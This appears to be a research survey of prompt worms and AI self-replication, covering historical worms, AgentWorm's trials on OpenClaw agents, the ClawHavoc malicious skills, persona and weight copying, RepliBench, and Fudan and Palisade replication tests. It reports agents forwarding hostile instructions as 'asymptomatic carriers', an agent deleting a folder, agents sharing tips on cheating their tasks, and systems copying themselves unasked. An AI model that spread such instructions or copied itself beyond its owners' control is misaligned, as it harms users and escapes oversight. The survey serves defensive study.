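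Emotet, a botnet that relied on several layers of servers, returned even after a large police operation. In January 2021 police in several countries seized its servers, and they later used its own update system to remove it from infected machines. By November it was back, rebuilt through machines that belonged to another botnet, TrickBot. People with the code and a supply of compromised machines could still start again.

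The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had issued a patch, and used peer-to-peer contact only as a backup in one of its versions. Security companies and domain registries blocked web addresses from which it was due to fetch instructions. This greatly restricted its operators but did not clean the infected machines, and millions stayed infected for more than a year. Hajime, which appeared in 2016 on devices such as cameras and home routers, coordinated through BitTorrent's public peer-to-peer directory, which defenders could not close without disrupting ordinary users. Hajime persisted, but researchers never found it attacking anyone, so it is better evidence of how hard such networks are to remove than of the damage they do.

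Sinkholing makes cleanup easier than splitting a botnet into isolated pieces does, because infected machines keep contacting the sinkhole and defenders can pass their addresses to internet providers. Splitting a botnet makes it harder for its operator to use, but also makes the infected machines harder for defenders to find and clean.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that better security has since made this much harder and that states have carried out the recent major attacks. The two most costly worms came in 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency.

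WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment. It stopped spreading after about seven hours because its creators had accidentally included a kill switch. The program checked a particular web address, and a security researcher registered that address without knowing this would stop the worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion. The shutdown depended on the attackers' mistake, so it is poor evidence that defenders could stop a similar worm as quickly.

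NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage by the same estimate. Its creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but companies around the world suffered severe losses. Like the Morris worm, it did far more harm than it was designed to do. Attackers who choose where a worm starts may have little control over where it spreads, particularly when its targets share networks with everyone else.

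### Worms in package registries

Since September 2025 worms have also spread through the registries where programmers publish software for others to reuse. The first, Shai-Hulud, struck npm, the main registry for JavaScript. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. Anyone who installed those could spread the worm further in the same way. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second version infected several hundred more in November.

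Shai-Hulud is the closest existing parallel to a harmful skill passing between agents. Developers downloaded it themselves from sources they already trusted, so it did not need to search for vulnerable machines. A popular package acts as a hub, and automatic updates install new versions without giving anyone a chance to hesitate. A maintainer's good reputation gives no protection once someone else is using their account.

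The registry's operator could delete packages and cancel publishing credentials, which no one could do across a fully permissionless network. But deletion does not remove copies developers have already installed, and stolen credentials for other services still work until their owners replace them. The return in November also shows that an operator can clean up one outbreak without removing the conditions that allow another.

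### Which lessons carry over to agents

Agents that act on a schedule would probably spread an instruction at a speed closer to Code Red's than to Slammer's. If each infected agent infected two others on average (an R of 2) and agents ran every half hour, new cases would double every half hour. People would have time to notice the outbreak, but judging by Code Red, many owners would not install a fix for more than a week. Agents that respond to messages as they arrive could spread the instruction much faster.

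Warnings need a route that neither the outbreak nor the response to it can block. A forum that goes offline to stop a harmful post may also block the correction, as the closed gateway did in 1988. Warnings between agents are also harder to verify. The alerts that Zhou and colleagues propose include proof of a software flaw, which a computer can test, but a warning about a harmful document is usually just more text from a stranger, and a false one could itself carry an attack.

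False members should work well for measurement, since an open agent network also admits anyone. Defenders could run agents that record what reaches them and so detect outbreaks that a survey of public posts would miss. False members would be less useful for disrupting an outbreak, because a botnet needs a continuing supply of commands, but an agent that has saved a harmful instruction in its memory can keep following it without further contact.

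Of the defences used against earlier worms, patching carries over least well to AI agents. Code Red and Slammer each relied on a specific programming error, and correcting it made a machine immune. Prompt worms instead exploit an agent's basic function of following instructions, as Edwards (2026) points out in *The rise of Moltbook*. Developers can make a model harder to fool, but no known patch removes the weakness completely. Filtering is also harder, because the malicious instructions travel among ordinary messages and agents can reword them as they pass them on.

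Unlike earlier worms, agents depend on access to a language model. When Edwards wrote in February 2026, most OpenClaw agents used models hosted by Anthropic or OpenAI, and either company could have cut off accounts spreading something harmful. Neither can cut off an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine, and the best open-weight models are now only some months behind the leading hosted ones.

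## Can a harmful instruction travel from agent to agent?

In laboratory tests, researchers have infected one agent with a harmful instruction and watched it pass to others without further help, for up to five steps, the most the tests allowed. As of December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly documented such a worm among agents in ordinary use, although attackers had planted hundreds of malicious skills for agents to install.

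### Three conditions for a chain

Developers can train a language model to give its owner's orders more weight than a stranger's message, but the model receives both as text, and no label reliably separates orders from information. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

Whatever misleads one agent can reach others through the messages that agent sends. Many designs allow this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and found that 10 pass free text between agents.

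For an instruction to keep travelling, each agent it reaches must do three things. The agent must accept the instruction, acting on it as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. It must keep the instruction at least until it next writes to another agent, and then include a working copy in something that the other agent will read.

Suppose an agent that has accepted an instruction keeps it with probability 0.8 and then, with probability 0.5, forwards it to five peers, each of which accepts it with probability 0.6. The reproduction number, or the average number of peers that accept the instruction from each such agent, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.2. Because this is above 1, the instruction spreads. Halving any one of the three probabilities lowers the number to 0.6, and the instruction dies out. Defenders can therefore stop a worm without making agents impossible to fool, provided they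 can make agents more likely to forget the instruction or less likely to forward it.

In some of the document-sharing tests described earlier, an agent's memory did not preserve the instruction. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the agent then never wrote it into a new document, so the spread stopped there. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) broke the chain deliberately by switching off permissions in one agent framework, the software on which agents run. An agent that could not send messages kept the instruction but did not infect other agents. An agent that could not write files could still pass the instruction on but did not retain it. Agents that reply to each other immediately may therefore need no lasting memory to sustain a chain, but an instruction that has to wait for an agent's next scheduled session must be stored.

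*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested ideas designed to make agents pass them on to other agents. The ideas died out unless the request to pass them on was explicit and central to the text. A prompt worm may therefore have to be conspicuous, which would make it easier for a wary model to recognise. The finding covers only the examples the researchers produced, and a more skilled attacker might find a subtler version that works.

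### The first demonstrations

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a prompt worm and named it Morris II, after the worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that search stored mail for relevant messages before drafting an answer. According to Nassi, quoted in Schneier (2024), an email containing a hostile instruction stays in the assistant's database until a user's question causes the assistant to retrieve it. The model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro in the tests) then follows the instruction and puts private data into its reply. When the reply reaches another person, that person's assistant stores it, and the process can begin again.

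In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, agents inside a single system passed the instruction directly to each other in their working messages, without stored mail. A third early experiment, Agent Smith, used a picture instead of text. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the researchers placed one hostile image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, and conversations between pairs of agents spread it to almost all of them.

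These experiments showed that a model would copy hostile material into its output and that another model would act on it. They were weaker evidence about software that people use. Morris II spread between simplified email assistants, and its instruction stopped affecting an assistant that no longer retrieved the email. Prompt Infection did not persist after a session ended.

All three are prompt worms, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes from worms that use a language model to break into computers. A prompt worm travels through the model, and the attacker needs no flaw in the computer's software.

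### AgentWorm: 2,250 trials on OpenClaw

*AgentWorm*, which first circulated in March 2026 as "ClawWorm", tested whether a harmful instruction could spread between agents running OpenClaw, a widely used program. Researchers from Peking University and four other universities ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one computer. Each agent had its own files and memory, and the agents were connected only by a simulated messaging channel.

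The researchers infected the first agent and prepared the web pages and skills for the attack. After that, the agents made all the decisions. The instruction could reach the second agent as a link to a web page, a recommended skill or the text of a message. The harmful task was to collect information about the host computer, waste its computing power or fetch further orders from the attacker. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of route and task on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

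A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instruction, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the instruction in its answer to an unrelated, harmless request. The second agent did all three in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Message text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
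| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most hostile messages and web pages but accepted nearly nine out of ten hostile skills. Only Kimi-K2.5 resisted hostile skills to any great extent, and it still failed about half the time.

The 63% figure understates spread in one respect, because it counts an agent that refused the harmful task but still forwarded the instruction as a failure. The average forwarding rate across the five models was 73%, and on every model agents forwarded the instruction more often than they carried out the task. On Kimi-K2.5, they forwarded it in 55% of cases and carried out the task in 48%. The researchers call agents that only forward the instruction "asymptomatic carriers", like people who spread a disease without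 falling ill. A safeguard that blocks only the harmful act would make such agents appear safe while the instruction kept spreading.

In another respect the figure is too high, because it includes repeated attempts on the same agent. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% on Kimi-K2.5 to 62% on MiniMax-M2.5, with an average of 46%. The paper's projection for 40,000 agents uses the higher rates from repeated attempts, so each "contact" in it represents a series of attempts. An attacker's message posted once in a busy forum would probably succeed less often.

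The researchers' figures suggest that success depended partly on what the instruction asked the agent to do, although they conclude that it did not. Success averaged 69% for collecting information and 57% for fetching further orders. When GLM-5 received the instruction as a message, the rates were 62% and 16%. However, no task was consistently the hardest. MiniMax-M2.5 fetched further orders in 90% of the web page trials and wasted computing power in only 42%. Models seem to differ in which instructions they treat as suspicious, so a worm with one purpose may spread well among agents running one model and poorly among agents running another.

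In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and the saved instruction was still there every time. Agents carried out the harmful task after 78 to 90% of the restarts, depending on how the instruction had reached them. The agents did not remove the instruction themselves, so recovery depended entirely on someone outside the agent noticing the problem.

To test longer chains, the researchers released the instruction 90 times, 30 for each route, and let it travel up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops as a skill, 4.1 as a web page and 3.0 as message text. Because of the five-hop limit, the tests do not show how far a skill could have gone. The paper names no other model for this test, so the chains presumably ran on its default, MiniMax-M2.5. That model was the easiest of the five to infect, so chains among agents on the others would probably be shorter.

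The team then tried Hermes Agent, which a different developer had built independently. Its security scanner blocked all the original hostile skills. The researchers adapted them until they passed, and in 60 trials the new versions succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. OpenClaw is therefore not the only framework with this weakness, but a framework's design can make an attack harder.

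Laboratory conditions favoured the worm. Real channels carry many other messages, which would make a hostile one less prominent, and human readers might notice a strange request and intervene. Messaging services may shorten or filter long texts. Some owners also change the default settings, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that a built-in OpenClaw setting that isolates the agent's tools from the host stopped the worm in every test. The *AgentWorm* researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower and less successful at each hop. But they used fixed templates for the hostile text and did not test which parts of the wording mattered, so an attacker who refined it might get higher success rates.

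### What happens to a reworded copy

An instruction in a web page or skill reaches every agent unchanged because they all receive the same file. When an instruction spreads through messages, each agent's model writes it out again, and the wording changes.

The changes make the instruction harder to filter, because a program that searches for one exact phrase will miss a version that words the same request differently. A defender who has captured one copy therefore cannot rely on it to find the rest. Network operators did not have this problem with the Slammer worm in 2003, because all its copies were alike.

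But rewording also weakens the instruction. In *AgentWorm*, text that began as an order from someone in charge came to read like a suggestion from a colleague, and its directions grew vaguer. Later agents had less reason to obey it and less information about what to do. This is the main reason message text succeeded at only 74% of hops, compared with the 96% given earlier for skills. Because each rewording weakens the instruction further, later hops probably succeed less often than that average.

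An attacker can spread a harmful instruction as a fixed file or as message text. A fixed file keeps its meaning over any number of hops, but defenders can recognise every copy and may be able to delete the page or package from which agents fetch it. Message text is harder to recognise and has no single source to delete, but it tends to lose its meaning as agents pass it on.

It is unclear how far defenders can rely on this fading. Zha and Wang ran a computer search for instructions that would survive summarising, paraphrasing and compression. The resulting instructions kept more of their purpose than ordinary ones, although strong compression still changed their exact wording. Zha and Wang give no figures for the improvement, so we can't tell how many more hops these instructions would survive. But their result does show that the fading measured in *AgentWorm* depends on the texts used in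 that study and is not a fixed property of language models.

### Crossing from one framework to another

Zha and Wang's May 2026 paper covers three open-source agent frameworks. It does not name them because the developers had not finished dealing with the weaknesses. The agents communicated through services such as Slack and Telegram, using accounts that the researchers controlled.

On each framework, one message from an ordinary account led to a chain of three infected agents. Nobody intervened after the first message. The agents' schedulers woke them, the saved instruction returned to the model's context, and the agents wrote it to a shared channel that other agents read. The researchers then produced a three-agent chain that crossed between frameworks. Unlike the *AgentWorm* team, they did not have to adapt the instruction to the new software, but without the frameworks' names we cannot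 tell whether they faced comparable obstacles.

The agents' schedules determine how fast such a chain spreads. Zha and Wang warn that if the intervals are short, an infection could reach every connected agent within minutes.

Their tests also show why limiting the permissions of the agents that strangers can reach may not be enough. An infected agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the instruction to one that could run code, and the second agent used that ability to do what the attacker wanted. In another test, an infected agent sent its own operating instructions and working files to an outside channel.

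Zha and Wang argue that, for agents, reading can be more dangerous than writing, although security specialists usually worry most about who can change a file. A hostile note in an agent's storage is dangerous only when the model rereads it with permission to act. This may happen days after the note arrived, so a filter that checks only new messages will miss it.

The success rates in this study deserve less weight than those in *AgentWorm*. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash both followed the instruction 100% of the time, in single steps and in chains, but the paper does not give the number of trials, so there may have been only a few. Both are also small models that had been superseded by 2026. Zha and Wang infer that the weakness lies more in the structure of agents than in any particular model. *AgentWorm* partly supports this, since all five models it tested were vulnerable, but success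 rates ranged from 40% to 84%, so the choice of model also matters a good deal. Zha and Wang do not claim that every deployment of the three frameworks is exploitable, and say that the risk depends on each agent's settings, permissions and exposure to messaging channels.

### Would newer models refuse?

All five models in *AgentWorm* are open-weight and date from around the beginning of 2026. Models from the largest American companies have since become more resistant. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker that the company trained to find prompt injections exposed severe weaknesses in OpenAI's earlier models. The company then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on the attacks, and the new model resisted 99.95% of the attacker's direct injections, IT Brief UK reported.

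At that rate, an infected agent would need an average of about 2,000 attempts to infect another, so almost any chain would end. But the average can mislead, because a text that fools one agent is likely to fool many others on the same model. The rate also measures resistance to one automated attacker, and people may try approaches that attacker did not.

The same attacker found prompt injections that copied themselves. OpenAI discovered them in June 2026 and published them on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes how an agent in a simulated environment would carry out a hostile task and also copy the instruction into an email, a file or a code comment. In one simulation, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the instruction. The email and file tests used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, while a longer attack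 through Slack messages succeeded against GPT-5.5, a full-size model.

OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the instruction but not a second agent accepting it, so they are weaker evidence of spread than *AgentWorm*. They matter because an automated search produced the attacks, and did so against models much stronger than those in Zha and Wang's study. OpenAI has made self-copying one of the attack goals it trains its models to resist.

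Claude models appear to have learned a similar caution. *Mind Viruses* reports that Claude Sonnet and stronger Claude models generally treated an idea as harmful if it came with a request to pass it on, even without being warned. One agent recognised such a request, refused to change its own settings and declined to pass the request to the next agent. If other developers train this habit into their models, conspicuous prompt worms will spread to fewer agents, though owners who keep running an older open-weight model will not benefit.

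### Why a skill is riskier than a message

In *AgentWorm*, hostile skills succeeded in 82% of trials and hostile messages in 55%. Much of the difference probably comes from how agents and their owners treat the two. An agent may read a message and do nothing about it, but it installs a skill in order to use it, and consults the skill's instructions whenever a relevant task comes up. By then, someone has usually already decided to trust the skill, often an owner who glanced at its name and description.

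Skills may also contain programs. A hostile message works only if the model takes each harmful step, but code in a skill can do damage even if the model doesn't identify the code's purpose. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that OpenClaw does not separate a skill's permissions from the agent's. A malicious skill can use the agent's files and stored passwords, and can act through accounts the agent is logged in to. To a bank or email provider, these actions look like the owner's.

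The publisher of a skill can still influence it after installation. Unit 42 found a skill that posed as a financial product adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time a user asked a question. The publisher earned commission from the links in those recommendations and could change them at any time. Even an owner who read the skill carefully when installing it could not have known what it would recommend later.

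The same points apply to any shared package or file that agents install or save, including a copied memory file. When a message persuades an agent to install something, one questionable decision has a lasting effect. Skills also help an attacker spread instructions unchanged, since each agent can recommend the package in its own words without altering its contents.

### ClawHavoc

Attackers began exploiting ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, within weeks of it becoming popular. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

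Most of the skills imitated things people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities, while 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own software. Skills in the main campaign claimed to need an additional program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the six other malicious skills, two hid a way for the attacker to take control of the computer, three offered a different fake program to cryptocurrency traders, and one copied the agent's private settings to an outside address.

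By 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number had more than doubled in two weeks, but the share had fallen to just under 8%. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports a higher total of 1,184 by 5 February, uploaded from 12 accounts, one of which was responsible for 677. Bitdefender, a security company cited by Unit 42, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. The companies looked at different sets of skills and may have treated deleted or duplicate entries differently. Koi's figures are the most useful because they come with a full list of the first 341 malicious skills.

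None of these numbers measures how many agents were infected, because a marketplace can hold hundreds of malicious skills that nobody installs, or a single one that thousands of users install.

Nothing in Koi's investigation indicates that the skills spread by themselves. The attackers uploaded them in bulk, and an agent or its owner had to find and install each one. *ClawHavoc*, a separate analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, also describes mass uploads and tricks that led users to download malware. An infected agent caused no new cases, so R was zero and the campaign grew only as fast as the attackers could publish. Closing their accounts was therefore an effective way to stop its growth, but would not be effective against a skill that its victims recommended to each other.

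The two kinds of attack may differ little in practice. An agent that installs a malicious skill has already accepted it and made it persistent. To become a worm, the skill would only have to make its host recommend it to other agents. *AgentWorm* tested this combination, and the attack succeeded in most trials. An agent could also recommend the skill unprompted if it found the skill useful, as with the bus timetable in the opening section.

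ClawHub introduced automatic screening after the February reports, and the early skills disappeared from the site or received a warning label. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, repeated the ClawHavoc approach with the same kind of lure but a different password-stealing program. Another company had publicly described a third skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

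One of the five skills drew agents into a financial scheme. Agents that installed it pooled cryptocurrency in the operator's account, and the operator could buy a new token cheaply before the agents' coordinated activity attracted outside buyers. This is an early real-world case of one party directing many strangers' agents at once. However, the agents joined by installing the skill, and Unit 42 does not report that they recruited each other.

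### Has a prompt worm spread outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a prompt worm spreading by itself among agents in ordinary use. OpenAI said in its September announcement that it had seen no sign of self-copying injections in real incidents, or anywhere outside its training and testing environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). A month earlier, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler still described such a worm as a future threat. He expected the danger to grow in late 2026 or early 2027, as more people let AI read their email and messages.

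Each known incident lacks part of the process. The ClawHavoc skills did not forward themselves. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 did, but it spread through stolen publishing credentials and did not need to persuade a model. Agents linked to OpenAI used a public wiki to leave each other advice about cheating on their tasks, as 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) recounts, but no outside attacker had planted an instruction there.

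The absence of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI can observe its own models and services much better than it can observe agents that run open-weight models on their owners' computers. Private messages between agents leave no public record, and a reworded instruction may look like ordinary conversation. People noticed the Morris worm within hours because it brought their machines to a halt, but a prompt worm that only passed itself on would give its victims no such warning.

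## Can agents copy themselves to new machines?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into other computers, started a working language model there and given it the same task. In the main published tests, researchers had prepared the machines, for example by planting weaknesses in them. Copying an agent's text files takes far less skill, but the copy then depends on whoever hosts its model.

### What each kind of copy needs

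In persona copying, an agent sends only its defining files to another server and starts the same free harness there, while in weight copying it also installs the model. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training, and they take up far more space than text. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 gigabytes, and a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 1,000 gigabytes.

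| | Persona copying | Weight copying |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | About 50 KB of text | 4 GB to 1 TB in the examples above |
| Time to send it at 10 megabits a second | Under a tenth of a second | About an hour to nine days |
| What the copy needs | A small server and access to a hosted model | Enough memory and processing power to run the model |
| Who pays to run it | Whoever pays for the calls to the model | Whoever owns the machine |
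| Who can stop it | The server's host, the model company or a payment service | The machine's owner or network provider |

An agent that runs on an open-weight model may not have to send the weights to the new machine. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, point out that it could download them again from a public site. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of Claude or GPT, so an agent that runs on one of those models would first have to steal them. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some companies have begun to guard against such theft.

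The two kinds of copying can also happen together. One compromised machine could run an open-weight model for many persona copies on other machines, so no model company could cut off their access.

### The case for persona copying

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that persona copying will become a practical problem before weight copying does. In its example, an owner called Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself. Overnight, the agent rents a server through her hosting account and sets up a second agent with the same personality. Nothing has gone wrong, because Alice asked for the copy. It becomes a problem if nobody watches the second agent, or if that agent runs on hosting that no particular person controls.

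According to the essay, the technical part of self-copying is easy for current models, and money is the harder part. Some hosting is free, and an owner may have left the agent with a saved payment card, but a copy needs an income to last. Agents have tried to earn one through prediction markets, small paid jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, and successes are hard to tell from hype because people are selling guides to making money with OpenClaw. Some people may also deliberately help agents copy themselves. The essay mentions Automaton, a project whose creator hopes to release self-replicating agents.

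A copy that does no obvious harm would be hard to notice, because to a hosting company it would look like any other small web application that calls a language model. Even so, the essay predicts damage on the scale of computer viruses, mostly scams, spam and wasted computing power, rather than a catastrophe.

One reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, objected that an effective agent needs an expensive model, and doubted that cryptocurrency scams could pay for many such agents. This reader also found the agent passive because it kept stopping to ask permission. The essay's author conceded in the discussion that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks in March 2026, so a self-copying agent would have had to use one of a few companies' models, and those companies could have blocked it. That protection has since weakened. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese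 company Z.ai, directed a full round of copying in Anthropic's tests in October.

The essay reports no tests of persona copying, but it proposes some, such as measuring whether an agent can keep itself running on rented hosting for a week and how often it would try to copy itself. The claim that persona copying is feasible therefore rests on each separate step being easy. The objection that agents are passive may still hold for agents that nobody has told to spread, but it does not apply to an agent whose owner wants copies.

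### Would the copies evolve?

*Personality Self-Replicators* also predicts that, once many persona copies are spreading, variation and selection will make them better at spreading. Selection requires that copies differ, that their differences pass to the next generation, and that those differences affect how many further copies each one makes. Persona files easily meet the first two conditions, because agents edit their own files and any copy starts with those edits.

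A small advantage in copying would be enough for an edited version of an agent to become the majority. Suppose most copies make an average of 1.1 further copies, while 1% carry an edit that raises the average to 1.3. After 30 generations, the edited version makes up about 60% of the population. The edit might make the agent better at earning money or more likely to copy itself.

Agents that copy themselves could evolve faster than living things, because an agent can look for the reason a previous copy failed and change its instructions accordingly, while a bacterium mutates at random. One reader added that agents could merge useful files from unrelated agents, and that selection would favour harmful copies that appear beneficial.

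The argument has limits, some of which the author acknowledged. Many lines of descent die out. This one's survival would depend on how well copies avoid notice by model companies, and on whether a typical edited copy does better or worse than its parent. No one has measured either. Editing text files also cannot make the underlying model more capable, although a copy could switch to a better one.

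Another reader expected the first successful copies to be numerous and cheap, because agents are bad at holding on to money and dividing it among many copies limits the loss when one is tricked out of its share. For example, funds that would buy one copy 500 million tokens (the word fragments in which model use is priced) would buy 100 copies 5 million each, which the reader thought was still enough to work with. The reader also warned that a partial clean-up, like an unfinished course of antibiotics, would leave behind the copies best able to withstand it.

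A rough calculation supports removing the remaining copies quickly, even when their number is already falling. Suppose 100 copies remain and each copy makes 0.9 more on average before someone shuts it down. The population will shrink, but it will still produce about 900 further copies before it dies out. If one in 1,000 of those has an edit that raises its own average to 1.3, the chance that such a version appears and becomes established is around 30%. If defenders push the average down to 0.5, the population produces only about 100 further copies, and the chance falls to around 4%. The edit rate is invented, so the figures show only that a shrinking population can still be dangerous and that faster removal leaves less time for such an edit to appear.

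### Does a persona survive a change of model?

The evolution argument assumes that copying a persona's text largely preserves its behaviour. An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 tested part of this assumption, using a persona that could also change a model's weights through further training (fine-tuning).

In 2025, a series of "awakened" personas spread among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These personas spoke of becoming and self-reflection, and persuaded people to post the prompts that had produced them. OpenAI suppressed them by training later models not to support them, routing suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service. Some users tried to move their personas to other companies' models, usually without much success. The prompts were still available, but they did not reliably produce the same character on a different model.

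The experimenters took one such persona from Reddit and trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that it strongly supported the persona. They then asked the persona what a successor should preserve. Its answers listed topics, vocabulary and behaviour to include, and things to avoid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these answers into a plan and played the user in 50 new conversations. The experimenters then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on only those 50 conversations.

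To measure the result, the researchers asked each model to rate seven descriptions of what it might be, on a scale from −2 to +2. Without any prompt describing the persona, ordinary GPT-4o rated the awakened description 1.08 points below the average of the other six. The version trained by the researchers rated it 0.88 points above that average, and the version trained to the persona's own specification rated it 1.38 above. The same 50 conversations had less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whose score rose only from 0.25 to 0.42.

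In a second test, the original persona read pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick its own. When its GPT-4o successor also had the persona's prompt, the original chose correctly 58% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It scored 52% against the retrained Llama with the prompt and 98% against the GPT-4o successor without the prompt.

These results suggest that much of the resemblance still came from the prompt. When the experimenters gave the prompt to GPT-4o with no extra training, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 78% of cases. The judgement was also unstable. The experimenters had rewritten the judge's instructions after an earlier version favoured exaggerated imitations.

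The experiment is evidence that a persona can help prepare another model to run it. It's much weaker evidence of self-replication, since the researchers supplied the training access, ran each stage and decided when to stop. The persona didn't acquire a server, and nobody tested whether its successor would make another copy. An exact likeness may not be necessary for the evolution argument, since a copy that sounds different but still spreads would count as a success.

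### RepliBench and the separate skills

Researchers have measured agents' ability to copy model weights. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups and also covers agents that copy themselves without the weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* credits RepliBench with describing that threat first.

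The best of the five models in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, or in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. A model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in just 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Models could already rent servers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but they had trouble passing companies' identity checks on new customers and keeping a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication.

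In its December 2025 trends report, the institute gave a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests for the best models of that year, up from about 5% for models from 2023. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real-world conditions.

A model can score well on each separate task and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. If it must complete four tasks in a row and has a 60% chance with each, it completes all four about 13% of the time. Retrying improves those odds, but some failures cannot be undone. For example, a hosting company that has closed an account for fraud may not allow a second attempt.

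### Starting a second copy at Fudan University

A month before RepliBench appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more alarming conclusion in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves. Each system combined a language model with a harness, and success meant starting a separate, working copy of the model. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

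OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their o3-mini and Gemini models on similar tasks and judged the risk to be minimal. Pan and colleagues say that their results challenge that judgement and that they followed the same evaluation protocol. But the disagreement is partly about what such a test proves.

The Fudan systems worked on computers that already held the model's files and could run them, so they did not have to find a new machine, get past its defences or pay for it. Copying files and starting a program is a routine task for a coding agent, so critics can fairly say the test measured skill in system administration more than ability to escape. On that view, 11 successes in 32 is a low score, and the companies' assessment could be right even if every Fudan result is sound.

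The researchers' best answer is that replication improved as models became more capable in general, so later systems could be expected to manage harder versions of the task. They also report cases where a system copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases bear on whether an agent might replicate unasked. The other weight-copying studies don't address this because their agents were told to spread. However, a test built around shutdown and replacement can make copying look like an obvious part of the assignment.

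### Palisade Research and copying between computers

Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the missing step in May 2026. Its agents had to break into another computer, leave a working model running there and give the new copy the same task. Each target computer had one of four common types of security weakness.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with about 6% for an Anthropic flagship model from a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, each succeeded in 33%. An older Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters succeeded in 6% to 19%.

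Claude's 81% success rate is for installing a different, open-weight model, not for copying itself. Claude's own weights are on Anthropic's servers, where the agent could not reach them. The next round of copying depends on how good the installed model is. If it performs like Qwen 3.6, the success rate drops to 33% after the first step.

Qwen 3.6 met the strict definition of self-replication, because its copies had the same weights and could repeat the task. In one run it spread from server to server. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to try slightly more than three suitable machines, on average, for the number of copies to grow. The main uncertainty is whether it could find that many, since Palisade supplied targets that were known to be vulnerable.

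Sceptics also doubt that such copying would go unnoticed. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen 3.6 fills 54 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size would stand out on many company networks if someone were monitoring the traffic. The target also needs a processor with enough memory to run the model, which rules out most office computers. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter reduces it to about 14 gigabytes but lowers its quality somewhat. An agent could also download the weights from a public site, which would look routine at a company that uses open-weight models.

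### A week on a network of 33 machines

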